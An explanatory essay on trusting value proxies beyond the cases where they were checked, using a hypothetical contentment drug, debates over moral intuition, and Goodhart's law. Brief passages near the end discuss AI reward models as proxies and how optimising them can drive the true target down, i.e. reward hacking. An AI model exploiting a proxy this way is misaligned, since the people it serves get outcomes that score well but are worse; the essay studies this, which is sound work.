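# How far to trust a value proxy outside the region where it was checked

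## What it means to check a proxy for value, and to go beyond the check

A proxy for value is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot observe directly. Governments survey life satisfaction because they want to know how well their citizens' lives are going. Drug trials often measure blood pressure when the real concern is strokes and deaths, and doctors call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint. Engineers train a reward model on human preferences and then use it to score an AI system's outputs, because there are too many for people to read. In these cases, people care about the target value, which is roughly how good an outcome is for those it affects. People come to trust a proxy when it matches better evidence on some range of cases, called its checked region, and they then use it on cases outside that region. There, the proxy may conflict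 with intuition, meaning a judgement that someone makes without applying the proxy or an explicit rule, or there may be no reason to believe either.

Officials like proxies partly because they can compare numbers, average them and defend them in a budget meeting. But Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that making a proxy more legible can make it less faithful to its target.

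### A score, a drug and an unfamiliar mind

Suppose a country's welfare ministry asks people, before and after each new programme, how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The ministry has checked this score on forty programmes, including bus routes, rent subsidies, job training and clinics, by interviewing people at length and looking at what they did afterwards, such as whether they stayed in the new flat or quit the new job. The average score before a programme was between 6 and 7.5, and no programme moved it by more than half a point. In thirty-five of the forty cases, the interviews and later behaviour confirmed the direction of the change. Then a firm offers a cheap drug, harmless to the body, that makes everyone content with whatever life they have. In a trial, it raises the average score from 6.8 to 9.6. Most people who hear of the plan oppose it.

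The ministry's good record is plausible. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that had followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for decades. They tested whether satisfaction with housing, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing job or going into hospital the next. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to experience these events, and the relationship was nearly linear. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single satisfaction rating predicted better than a set of economic and social variables, though often by a tiny margin. No model built on the rating explained more than about a fifth of the variation in these events. The interviews also have a real counterpart. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, studied 335 families,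 each a student and two parents, and found that people's ratings of their own well-being and informants' ratings of it were equally valid.

Repeating these checks on the drug would not help much. A person who is content with everything doesn't move out of their flat or leave their spouse, tells the interviewer that all is well, and looks cheerful to their family. Behaviour, interviews and relatives' reports would therefore all confirm the score, whether or not the drug had made anyone's life better. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors, meaning that the sources tend to be wrong on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

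It is also not obvious that the score is wrong. On mental-state theories of welfare, only how experience feels from the inside is good or bad for a person, and on some of these theories the drug is exactly as good as its score indicates. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience they want at the cost of contact with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the participants in a test by the philosopher Dan Weijers were against plugging in, as were 71% in one by Hindriks and Douven. The drug, unlike the machine, leaves people in their own homes and jobs, but these figures suggest that unease about it would be widespread. It is less clear how much that unease should count, since Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes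 the refusals to an irrational preference for things as they are.

If someone asks the ministry to score a mind unlike any human's, the number has no track record for such minds, and people's intuitions are weak or contradictory. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attempted something close to this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They adapted a human questionnaire on topics such as autonomy, purpose in life and self-acceptance, and gave it to language models in several wordings with the same meaning. Rewording the questions generally changed the answers, though not at random. In a separate experiment, they let models move among four virtual rooms containing letters. One room's letters matched interests the model had stated earlier, and the other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The models' choices correlated with their stated preferences, more in some models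 and conditions than in others.

Tagliabue and Dung reason that if several independent measures move together, they most likely measure the same thing. But these measures may not be independent, because a model's training shapes both what it writes about its preferences and which room it picks. The match could therefore come from the training and have nothing to do with welfare. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their methods measure welfare, and they set aside the question of whether the models have any.

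### Valid for what, and on whom

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues think it makes sense to ask whether the ministry's score is valid without specifying what it will be used for. On their account, an instrument is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the readings.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, tries to make that definition precise and finds no version that works:

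- Suppose that all variations in the attribute must move the reading, and that nothing else may. Then even the best intelligence test fails, because mood and motivation move the marks too.
- Suppose that some variations need only move it sometimes. Then a survey of leisure travel is a valid intelligence test wherever intelligence raises income a little and income pays for trips.
- A fixed bar somewhere in between will be too low for some purposes and too high for others.

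One could retreat to degrees and say that instruments are simply more or less valid. His reply turns on two properties of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Take two invented tests for depression, A with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0.6, and B the other way round. A well-regarded measure of causal strength, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of a positive result without the condition from the probability with it, which works out as

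$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Both tests get 0.6, but which one is better depends on what the doctor is trying to do. Test A misses nobody who has depression, so a doctor who wants to rule it out needs A. Confirming depression requires B, because B never raises a false alarm.

Borsboom's side can answer that "valid" doesn't mean "good", so a poor instrument may still be valid. Larroulet Philippi objects that people use "valid" to approve an instrument for use, yet on Borsboom's view critics of a biased test would have to keep calling it valid. For the ministry, this part of the dispute is mostly about words, because either way it has to find out whether the score is any good for judging the drug.

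Professional testers tie validity to purpose. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with other bodies, attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The 2014 edition rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" and makes anyone who wants to use a test for a new purpose responsible for the new evidence.

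Guidance on life-satisfaction surveys has similar limits. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), written for national statistics offices, covers late adolescents and adults and leaves children to a separate publication. It treats a person's evaluation of their life as one of three components of subjective well-being, alongside moods and a sense of meaning, and subjective well-being as one part of well-being. It also advises against letting one member of a household answer for another, although Zou and colleagues found informants' ratings as valid as people's own. These positions are compatible because an informant may be good enough for testing a scale but still be the wrong source for a national statistic.

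Medicine calls this the "context of use". *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* explains that regulators require one for every biomarker (a measurable sign of a biological process). *Functional Vascularization in Tumor Organoid and Tumor-on-Chip Models*, a review of laboratory-grown tumour models, divides it into purpose, population, model boundary and the decision to be made.

People don't always follow the rule. Regulators issued a formal opinion qualifying certain spinal-fluid proteins for selecting patients in Alzheimer's trials. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* reports that 26 later trials used the proteins as entry criteria, but only six kept to the qualified context, "high tau and low Aβ1-42". Part of the trouble was that nobody had made clear what counted as high or low, which made it easy to leave the checked region by accident. Still, a biomarker may work well in a context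 that no regulator has looked at, and the same is true of any proxy outside the region where it was checked.

"Validated" here means only that the ministry can use the score to tell whether an ordinary programme has helped or harmed adults in this country, provided that the programme moves the average by half a point or less.

### Three ways out of the checked region

The most obvious way to go beyond the check is to apply the proxy to a new kind of case. Larroulet Philippi mentions an anxiety or self-esteem scale that researchers validated in France and would like to use in Chile. Even with a good translation, they do not assume it will be valid there. Giving a psychological questionnaire to a language model is a far more drastic example, because the model shares neither a nervous system nor an evolutionary history with the people psychologists used to develop the questionnaire.

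A second way to leave the checked region is to get a score more extreme than any in the check. A mercury thermometer tracks temperature well down to about −39 °C, where mercury freezes and the reading is no longer reliable. Questionnaires have limits too. If the highest possible answer is 10, large differences in how people's lives are going may not show up near the top of the scale. There is also usually less evidence at the ends. Most of the German and Australian answers in Kaiser and Oswald's data lay between 7 and 10, and they make their strongest claim about a straight line for the part of the scale with many answers. An average of 9.6 is well beyond anything the ministry has compared with interviews.

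It is hardest to notice that a proxy is being used outside the region where it was checked when the cases look familiar but the link between proxy and target has changed. The Hamilton scale, a seventeen-question measure of depression, includes questions about sleep because depression disturbs sleep. If ordinary depressed patients take a sleeping pill, their scores may improve even though their depression does not. The patients and their scores both look typical, but the scores improved because the pill acted on sleep directly, without relieving the depression.

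In symbols, let $V$ be the target value and $P$ the score. The ministry's check estimates

$$E[V \mid P = p],$$

the average target value among cases that score $p$. With a new kind of case, the estimate comes from the wrong population. With an extreme score, there are no data at that $p$. With a changed link, there are plenty of data at that $p$, and they describe a relation that no longer holds.

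The contentment drug leaves the checked region in more than one way at once, so a weaker dose makes a clearer test. Suppose it raises the average score from 6.8 to 7.2. The people are the ministry's usual citizens and the gain is no larger than a good rent subsidy achieves, but the drug raises the score in a way that none of the forty programmes did. Whether that breaks the link between the score and welfare depends on what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks that welfare is only contentment will say that the link is intact. So even deciding whether the ministry has left the checked region can require a view about the target value, which the ministry cannot observe.

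Three terms from statistics and machine learning apply here. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases on which someone checked a proxy and the cases on which they use it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection covers methods for flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained or checked on. A trust region limits how far choices guided by the proxy may move from the reference distribution, which is the spread of cases from which the checked ones came. A ministry with a trust region might use the score only when choosing between programmes with expected gains of half a point or less. An OOD detector should easily flag an average of 9.6, but it will miss the weak dose if its only inputs are people's ages, incomes and scores.

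### Four policies

The ministry has four broad options, and decision theorists have worked out formal rules for several of them.

The ministry can follow the proxy and approve the drug. The score has been right thirty-five times out of forty, and the public's distaste may come only from unfamiliarity. But that record comes from decisions about buses and clinics, not drugs. An official who searches for the highest score is also likely to choose options whose scores overstate their value.

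It can follow intuition and refuse. People who recoil from the drug may be responding to something real that the questionnaire leaves out, such as whether their contentment would have anything to do with their lives. But no one has checked whether those reactions are reliable for contentment drugs either.

Hedging means basing the choice on more than one source, or following one source only part of the way. The ministry could count any gain above half a point as half a point, which would put the drug level with the best programme so far. It could also offer the drug only to people in lasting misery who ask for it. Either would limit the damage if the score is badly wrong. But someone has to choose the cap or the weights, and the forty programmes don't show how to set them for a drug.

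Finally, the ministry can abstain, which means declining to decide on the evidence it has and instead keeping to its default, gathering more evidence or passing the case to someone else. This is appealing when a mistake would be hard to undo. But under the default, people whom the drug would have helped stay as unhappy as they were. And waiting for more evidence only makes sense if it can help the ministry decide, which interviews with contented people may not do.

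With the unfamiliar mind, following either the questionnaire or intuition is close to guessing, and so is a compromise between them. That leaves abstaining, but abstaining requires a default, because someone still has to decide whether to keep the system running and on what tasks. It is unclear what that default would be.

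## Whether intuition is any safer in unfamiliar cases

People who recoil from the contentment drug are relying on a proxy too. Their intuitions about what is good for a person come from watching friends, children and colleagues do well or badly, mostly in lives much like their own. If the ministry distrusts its score because it has no track record with drugs, it should also ask whether the public's distaste has one.

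### Calibrating a telescope, calibrating a judgement

Moral philosophers usually adjust general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, attributes whatever authority the method has to its likeness to science, where theory and observation correct each other in the same way. But scientists can check where their observations come from. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had put them there. The way to answer them was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance to see what it distorted.

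In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe explains why Cummins thinks intuition can't pass such a test. Calibrating intuition requires comparing it with correct answers on the same subject, such as what is right or what is good for people. Those answers can't come from intuition itself, or from another source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts. Cases on which everyone already agrees don't help either, because a test that everyone is bound to pass detects nothing. The remaining option is a fully worked-out theory that is credible for other reasons, such as being simple and fertile. But anyone who had such a theory could use it to settle the hard cases directly, so Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

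The ministry's score fails the same test, because the ministry checked it against interviews that nobody has calibrated against how well people's lives are really going.

Irikefe takes this sort of result as a sign that the standard is too strict. Galileo's contemporaries knew the size and shape of a tower by looking at it. An eye specialist who tests a patient with a letter chart relies on their own eyesight and, if that has been tested, on the eyesight of whoever tested it. Cummins's conditions would make it impossible to calibrate vision, which people do routinely.

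The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued that sight and touch can at least check each other, whereas it is hard to divide intuitions into kinds that do the same. Irikefe replies that touch is uncalibrated too. It is, but the cross-check is still worth having because sight and touch work by different mechanisms, so it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong about the same object in the same way. We have no such assurance about two moral intuitions in the same head. Irikefe has shown that Cummins asks too much, but not that intuition is checked in the way perception is.

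His positive case is more interesting for the ministry because it concerns extrapolation. The philosopher Edouard Machery points out that Galileo's telescope had been checked on towers but never on craters, and that opponents such as Martin Horky used this against him. Trusting the telescope on craters requires some understanding of lenses and light, which gives a reason to expect the same distortions in both places. Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues call this "extrapolative calibration", which combines a checked set of cases with a theory of how the instrument works that justifies trusting it on other cases. They think that intuition could be calibrated this way in principle, but that nobody has a theory good enough to show that intuition's reliability on ordinary cases extends to philosophers' cases.

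Irikefe thinks people judge a philosopher's case with the same everyday skill they use to tell that a friend is upset or an action was cruel, so the skill should still work as long as the case is "mundane", meaning that it could easily happen given how the world is now. Winning the lottery is improbable but mundane, since only a few balls have to fall differently, while a person splitting in two is not mundane. In one of his mundane cases, a man phones a hospital, hears that a patient with his wife's name is there, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. She is, but in a different one. In a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages, between roughly 70% and 90% of people said that the man didn't know his wife was in hospital, as most philosophers do.

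This is good evidence that the judgement is stable. Irikefe relies on experiments like this one to settle whether a case produces reliable judgements, and they look for effects of culture, wording and order. They would miss an error that everyone makes consistently, just as repeated weighing would not reveal that a scale always reads two kilos heavy. One could perhaps argue that "knowledge" means whatever competent speakers apply the word to, which leaves little room for everyone to be wrong about it, but that is much harder to believe about what is good for people.

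The reply also doesn't cover the cases that worry the ministry. Irikefe defends intuition only about mundane cases. A weak dose of the contentment drug may well count as one, given how many people already take something for their mood. But his criterion has a gap when the case involves a mind unlike any human's. Language models exist, so questions about how to treat them are mundane in his sense. Yet he trusts intuition in mundane cases partly because they involve the same biological and physical processes as everyday life, and a language model shares none of the biology.

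### Rules of thumb outside their range

In psychology, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives quick answers and is usually right. Much of everyday morality seems to consist of such rules, like keeping promises, not lying, and not pushing people off high places. Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, argues that these rules produce our moral intuitions and that we should expect them to go wrong systematically in thought experiments, where the reasons behind a rule may be missing. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. In nearly everyone's experience, real or imagined, pushing people off bridges does more harm than good, but the example stipulates that in this case it doesn't.

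It's easy to show that a factual heuristic has led to an error. Someone who judges how common a cause of death is by how readily examples come to mind can check the estimate against mortality figures. No such check exists for the footbridge case, in which pushing one person to their death would save five. A utilitarian, who thines that the right act is the one with the best overall results, can call the refusal to push an error produced by a heuristic. An opponent can answer that "maximise the total" is itself a rule of thumb, which works for planning bus routes but fails on the footbridge. So the appeal to heuristics is a reason to expect errors in unusual cases, but it doesn't identify which of two conflicting judgements is wrong.

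Klampfer also thinks that thought experiments have a poor record, since they have brought hardly any controversy in moral philosophy closer to resolution. That could equally be because the controversies are hard. He is more persuasive when he compares a thought experiment with an opinion poll. When a pollster asks whether torturing a suspected terrorist for vital information can be justified, everyone treats the replies as people's opinions, but when a philosopher asks the same question through a story about a ticking bomb, the replies are treated as evidence about the morality of torture. Anyone who wants to treat them differently needs to explain why.

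The neuroscientist and philosopher Joshua Greene has tried to say more exactly where quick judgements go wrong. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reconstructs his argument in three premises. The first is that people make moral judgements with two systems, an automatic one tied to emotion and a slower "manual" one that reasons consciously, and should trust the manual one more on unfamiliar problems. The second is that many important moral problems, such as climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar. The third is that brain scans suggest that judgements based on rights and duties come from the automatic system, while those based on overall consequences come from the manual one. Greene concludes that people should lean towards judgements based on consequences when a problem is unfamiliar.

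The brain evidence is shaky. Dale notes that one of the three regions Greene assigns to reasoning, the posterior cingulate cortex, is mainly associated with emotion, as Greene acknowledges, and that another appears on both of his lists. But the ministry doesn't need that premise. Greene's reason for the first premise matters more here, which is that automatic responses work well only after trial and error has shaped them. The errors may have been our ancestors' (fear of snakes), our culture's (fear of guns) or our own (fear of hot stoves). On this view intuition, much like the score, has a checked region, which covers the kinds of case in which somebody has suffered for getting it wrong.

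The manual system is not necessarily safe outside that region. Reasoning about the drug has to start from some premise about what makes a life go well, and the support for "higher satisfaction means a better life" comes from the same ordinary cases. If that premise no longer holds, careful reasoning from it still gives a wrong answer.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Dale spends most of his paper trying to make that precise and gives up. Much of the task is familiar even in Greene's own example, a first driving lesson, because the learner can already coordinate hand and eye, has ridden in cars for years and has probably played with toy ones. An old problem like disease, in turn, comes with a new patient, new treatments and new costs each time. If every problem mixes old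 and new, Greene needs a threshold for how much must be new, and Dale can't find one that isn't arbitrary. It would also have to vary between people, since climate change is familiar to the daughter of two climate scientists but may not be to her friend.

Dale's conclusion that the concept should go seems too quick. Most useful distinctions have unclear boundaries, and the ministry only needs to know that its citizens' intuitions deserve less weight as cases get stranger. Dale also treats familiarity from exposure as the same as familiarity from trial and error. The climate scientists' daughter has thought about the problem for years, but nothing that happened to her would have revealed a mistake in her moral judgements about future generations. By Greene's own reasoning, trial and error is what makes automatic responses trustworthy, and she hasn't had it.

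The ordinary language philosopher Avner Baz raises a similar objection to philosophers' examples. People who misjudge what someone else knows in daily life may suffer for it, but the only risk in misjudging a philosopher's story is disagreeing with other philosophers. Irikefe replies that answers to such stories are connected to the rest of life. He cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which people more willing to sacrifice one person for several were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000. The correlation was 0.25, so either measure accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. Both measures were questionnaires, and whose answers were right could not be determined from either.

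*Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of online lecture notes, raises a further difficulty based on the study of other quick mental processes. These trade accuracy for speed and make characteristic mistakes that persist even in experts. If moral judgement works the same way, it may be unreliable in some situations that look quite ordinary, and people would not notice anything strange. The notes also give the best reason for hope, which is that the parts of a bizarre case may all be familiar. The footbridge is bizarre as a whole, but most people know what it is to betray someone, to use someone, or to have no good option. To rely on this, one would have to list the parts, show that each is familiar, and show that combining them adds nothing new. Nobody seems to have done this for the footbridge, let alone for the drug.

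### Strange cases on purpose

Philosophers use strange examples deliberately, because morally relevant features tend to occur together in ordinary life. Violence, for instance, usually does more harm than good, so everyday cases can't show whether it would still be wrong when it did more good than harm. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends unrealistic pairs of cases as a way to separate such features. In the footbridge case, the bystander pushes a heavy man and uses him as a means of stopping the trolley. In Switch, the bystander turns the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person as a side effect. The same number of people live and die in both cases, but most philosophers think that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man isn't. If they're right, something about how the death comes about makes a moral difference.

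A good experiment of this kind is poorly suited to intuition because it deliberately separates properties that normally go together. Machery, whose objections Kauppinen reports, thinks this separation is one reason people judge philosophers' cases badly. His other reasons are that the cases are unusual and that irrelevant details influence the verdict.

Training doesn't obviously help. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers to rate how bad the act was in each case. The two acts were rated equally bad by 54% of them when Switch came first and by 73% when the footbridge came first. In a later study, they asked philosophers to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. The figures were lower, about 23% and 39%, but the order still mattered.

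Kauppinen thinks these experiments test the wrong thing, because philosophers answering at a keyboard, with no theory in mind and no reputation at stake, aren't using the cases the way philosophers normally do. He thinks their skill shows when they have a particular hypothesis in mind and compare a case with similar ones. He explains the order effect by saying that seeing the footbridge case first makes the reason against harming people more salient, which is enough to shift the weak intuition that turning the trolley in Switch is fine. Seeing Switch first doesn't shift the footbridge verdict, because that intuition is strong. Philosophers can correct for this by comparing many cases and giving weak intuitions little weight, as the ethicist Jeff McMahan did when he declined to claim victory from a case that happened to favour his own theory.

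The explanation is plausible for Switch, but another result that Kauppinen reports is hard to reconcile with it. Alex Wiegmann and his colleagues gave professional ethicists a footbridge case with nine people on the track. Pushing was acceptable to 32% when this case came first and to 55% when it followed a complicated case with six options. Kauppinen attributes the ethicists' answers to the six-option case to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look good, and says that sensible philosophers refuse to form intuitions about such complicated cases. That may be right about the six-option case, but it doesn't explain why the supposedly strong verdict on the footbridge case moved by 23 percentage points afterwards.

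Kauppinen admits that he doesn't know how to test for the skill he has in mind, except by using one's own judgement about other people's judgements. He also cites the philosopher Regina Rini's worry that the conditions in which philosophers are best placed to judge a case are often those in which a prior commitment is most likely to bias them. So the defence leaves intuition about as untested as the ministry's score was before anyone interviewed a tenant. Intuition may be very good. Philosophers' criticism of one another probably removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't remove a mistake they all share.

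### Theories that agree until they don't

Even perfect intuition about ordinary cases might not settle what to do in extreme ones. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starts from the fact that two strongly correlated traits rarely peak in the same person. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the strongest arm and the strongest grip usually belong to different people. The same is true of different measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are.

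Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy". Her father says that a healthy millionaire with a loving family must be happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. These lessons fit equally well whether "happy" means life satisfaction or positive emotion. Two children could learn different concepts from them and agree almost all their lives, until someone asks whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

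The ministry's case can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Let $\Delta c$ be the change that a programme makes to people's contentment and $\Delta e$ the change in how much they do with their lives. Two officials judge the overall effect by slightly different rules:

$$W_1 = 0.6\,\Delta c + 0.4\,\Delta e, \qquad W_2 = 0.4\,\Delta c + 0.6\,\Delta e.$$

A rent subsidy raises contentment by 0.3 and activity by 0.2. The first official scores it 0.26 and the second 0.24, so both approve. They will agree on whether a programme is an improvement whenever it moves both quantities in the same direction. The drug raises contentment by 2.8 and lowers activity by 2.8, so the first official scores it +0.56 and the second −0.56. The ministry's checks confirmed only the direction of each change, so its thirty-five successes would have supported both rules equally, and more successes of the same kind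 would not have favoured either.

Alexander thinks the same has happened to moral theories. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But if they follow their theories far enough, he says, utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin and believers should spend eternity singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes. He compares this to the Bay Area's trains, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. He also notices that his comparison with correlated traits understates the disagreement. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a believer would consider a universe of drugged rats an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. In the example above, this corresponds to the two quantities moving in opposite directions, so that each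 official's best result is a disaster for the other.

Alexander regards this as a problem for people who, like him, think morality depends on what we mean by it. He says anyone who believes in objective moral facts should just do what is right. But believing that such facts exist doesn't help anyone find them. If the only evidence for a theory is that it fits ordinary cases, and its rivals fit them just as well, a believer in moral facts has no better guide than Alexander does in cases where the theories disagree.

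### Where to get off the train

Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, have their own railway metaphor, the "train to crazy town". A person boards because a theory gives sensible advice about charity. The next stop may be giving up much of one's income for strangers, and a later stop is the rats on heroin. Most passengers want to get off before that, but they disagree about whether there is a good reason to choose one stop over another.

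People who reject a theory's conclusion whenever it feels wrong will never let the theory correct them. Yet part of its value lay in correcting them, for instance about how little distance matters to someone who is starving. They will also rely on intuition most where Greene and Klampfer think it is worst. Accepting every conclusion, on the other hand, means trusting the theory beyond the cases where it has been checked. A principled alternative is to stop using the theory where the checked cases stop. An engineer treats a formula for the stretch of a spring this way, using it only up to a certain load. But she found that limit by loading springs until the formula failed. Nobody can run that test on a theory of value, and anyone who tries to draw the line faces Dale's difficulties about unfamiliarity again.

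Stopping on principle also leaves the question unanswered. One reader who commented on Alexander's post was content with that. He no longer answers questions in which every option is repugnant, and thinks the task is to keep the world within the range where moral questions can be answered. This policy is hard to fault for thought experiments, but the ministry has a drug application to rule on and cannot abstain, because refusing the drug is also a decision.

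### Which judgements to feed in

Reflective equilibrium gives neither principles nor cases the final word, so it may be a natural method to consider here. John Rawls, who made the method famous, asked people to begin from their considered judgements, which they hold steadily and without strong emotion or self-interest. Someone who follows him has to decide whether to include judgements about unfamiliar cases among the starting points, and both options have drawbacks.

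Cummins describes prediction in science as projecting what is known onto "uncharted territory", and says that a projection is only as convincing as one's confidence in the observations and in the pattern drawn from them. If judgements about strange cases are used to form the principles, confidence in the observations falls, because the principles will partly reflect judgements that may be misfires. Leaving those judgements out lowers confidence in the pattern instead, because any number of incompatible principles fit the ordinary cases, as the two officials' rules do, and there is then little to support applying one of them to the drug.

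One could give intuitions about unfamiliar cases less weight. This works reasonably well if the errors are scattered, because many poor judgements can still favour the right answer when combined. If the errors all lean in one direction, giving the intuitions less weight makes the resulting mistake smaller but doesn't remove it.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, doubts that reflective equilibrium can settle the matter. Rawls's version gives realistic cases no automatic priority over outlandish ones. It also requires people to consider every reasonable argument, including arguments that some of their judgements shouldn't count. Greene's attack on intuitions about duties is one such argument, so people using the method must also weigh the dispute over which judgements to count. McPherson also notes that favouring plausible general principles over judgements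 about outlandish cases makes it much easier to defend the view that only consequences matter.

He also suspects that the result depends on the order in which people consider things. If people judge the footbridge case differently after Switch, they may well end up with different principles after hearing the same arguments in a different order, and then there is no single answer to what they would believe in equilibrium. Coherence also doesn't filter out bad starting points. Someone who firmly believes that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely can build a stable outlook around that belief.

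Kauppinen has a partial answer. He says that principles such as "it is bad to treat people as mere tools" are plausible in their own right, and that when a principle and a case judgement each have some credibility of their own, their agreement can make both more credible. This is correct, but how much credibility the agreement adds depends on whether they would have agreed even if both were wrong.

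### When proxy and intuition learned from the same cases

The same doubt applies to the ministry's score and the public's intuition. The people who wrote the satisfaction question and the public both learned what a good life looks like from similar lives around them, in which contented people were mostly healthy, busy and loved. If two sources are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right about 94% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. If they always make the same errors, they will be right only 80% of the time when they agree, so the second source adds nothing. Decision theory addresses how much weight to give two sources between these extremes.

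An unfamiliar mind is the more worrying example, because the proxy and intuition may agree about it. Suppose a language model gives cheerful answers to a well-being questionnaire and also seems happy to the people who talk to it. Both the questionnaire and people's impressions are based on experience with humans, who usually have feelings if they can talk fluently about them, so both could be wrong for the same reason. Asking more people or using a second questionnaire would repeat any such mistake.

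The score and the public disagree about the drug, and their shared origins make that disagreement more informative. Both are based on the same cases, so they should agree wherever the old pattern holds. When they disagree, the most likely explanation is that the new case has separated things that used to go together, here contentment and its normal causes. That is a reason to stop relying on the score's thirty-five successes, but not yet a reason to side with the public. People do have one piece of information that the score lacks, since they know the contentment came from a drug. Mental-state theorists and their critics disagree about whether that matters to how well someone's life is going, and the ordinary cases gave neither side much reason to find out.

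## What a checked correlation guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

The two officials who weighed contentment against activity agreed about every ordinary programme but scored the drug +0.56 and −0.56. The gap was no larger only because both used simple weighted sums. If a programme's value can depend on the satisfaction score in any way, two people can agree on everything the ministry has checked and disagree about the drug by any amount.

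Let $x$ be the number of points by which a programme raises the average score, and take two invented accounts of what the rise is worth:

$$V_A(x) = x, \qquad V_B(x) = x - c\,\max(0,\; x - 0.5)^2.$$

They are identical up to half a point, which is as far as the ministry's checks went. After that $V_A$ keeps rising and $V_B$ bends over and turns down, at a speed set by the constant $c$. With $c = 1$:

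| Rise in score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 (the drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth under $V_A$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Worth under $V_B$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −2.49 |

With $c = 10$ the drug is worth about −50. The two curves have the same slope at half a point, so the ministry would get no warning as it approached the edge. Any guarantee about the drug therefore needs an assumption that the checks don't provide. For example, if the ministry assumed that value never falls by more than two points for each extra point of score, the drug would be guaranteed to be worth at least 0.5 − 2 × 2.3 = −4.1. That guarantee gives no reason to approve the drug, and someone would still have to justify the limit of two points.

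Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe the same problem in machine learning, where far more predictors fit a finite set of training data than are also right about everything else. They infer that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation. The inference that this point can't be located in advance is sound if the data are the only evidence. But they also think it plausible that the target ends up falling by default, which doesn't follow from the number of functions that fit. We know how mercury expands, for example, so we don't expect a thermometer that works up to 40 °C to run backwards at 41 °C.

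### If the same line continues

The most convenient assumption is that the relation between proxy and target keeps its shape. Put the score $P$ and the target value $V$ on a standard scale, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the reference distribution, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$E[V \mid P = p] = r\,p.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, an option scoring 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected target value of 2.4. Actual values vary around 2.4 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so about 95% of such options lie between 1.2 and 3.6. The expected value is lower than the score because of regression to the mean, since a very high score usually includes some favourable error. An official who expects 3 will overestimate the option's value on average, but picking the highest score is still the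 right choice.

All of this holds only if the line extends that far. Suppose the ministry's forty programmes raised the score by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The drug's 2.8 points are then more than 17 standard deviations above average, and the formula gives it an expected target value of nearly 14. That estimate isn't credible, because no programme in the check was more than two standard deviations above average. The weak dose raises the score by 0.4, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above average and within the range that was checked. It is still uncertain, though, whether a drug belongs to the population that produced the line.

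### When extreme scores are mostly error

Goodhart's law is the old warning that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the target plus an error. They represent optimisation by keeping only the options whose proxy exceeds some bar, and then raising the bar as far as it will go. This can end in four ways:

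| Outcome | As the bar rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and target stay correlated, and the average target goes to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the average target still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | The average target stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average target goes to its minimum |

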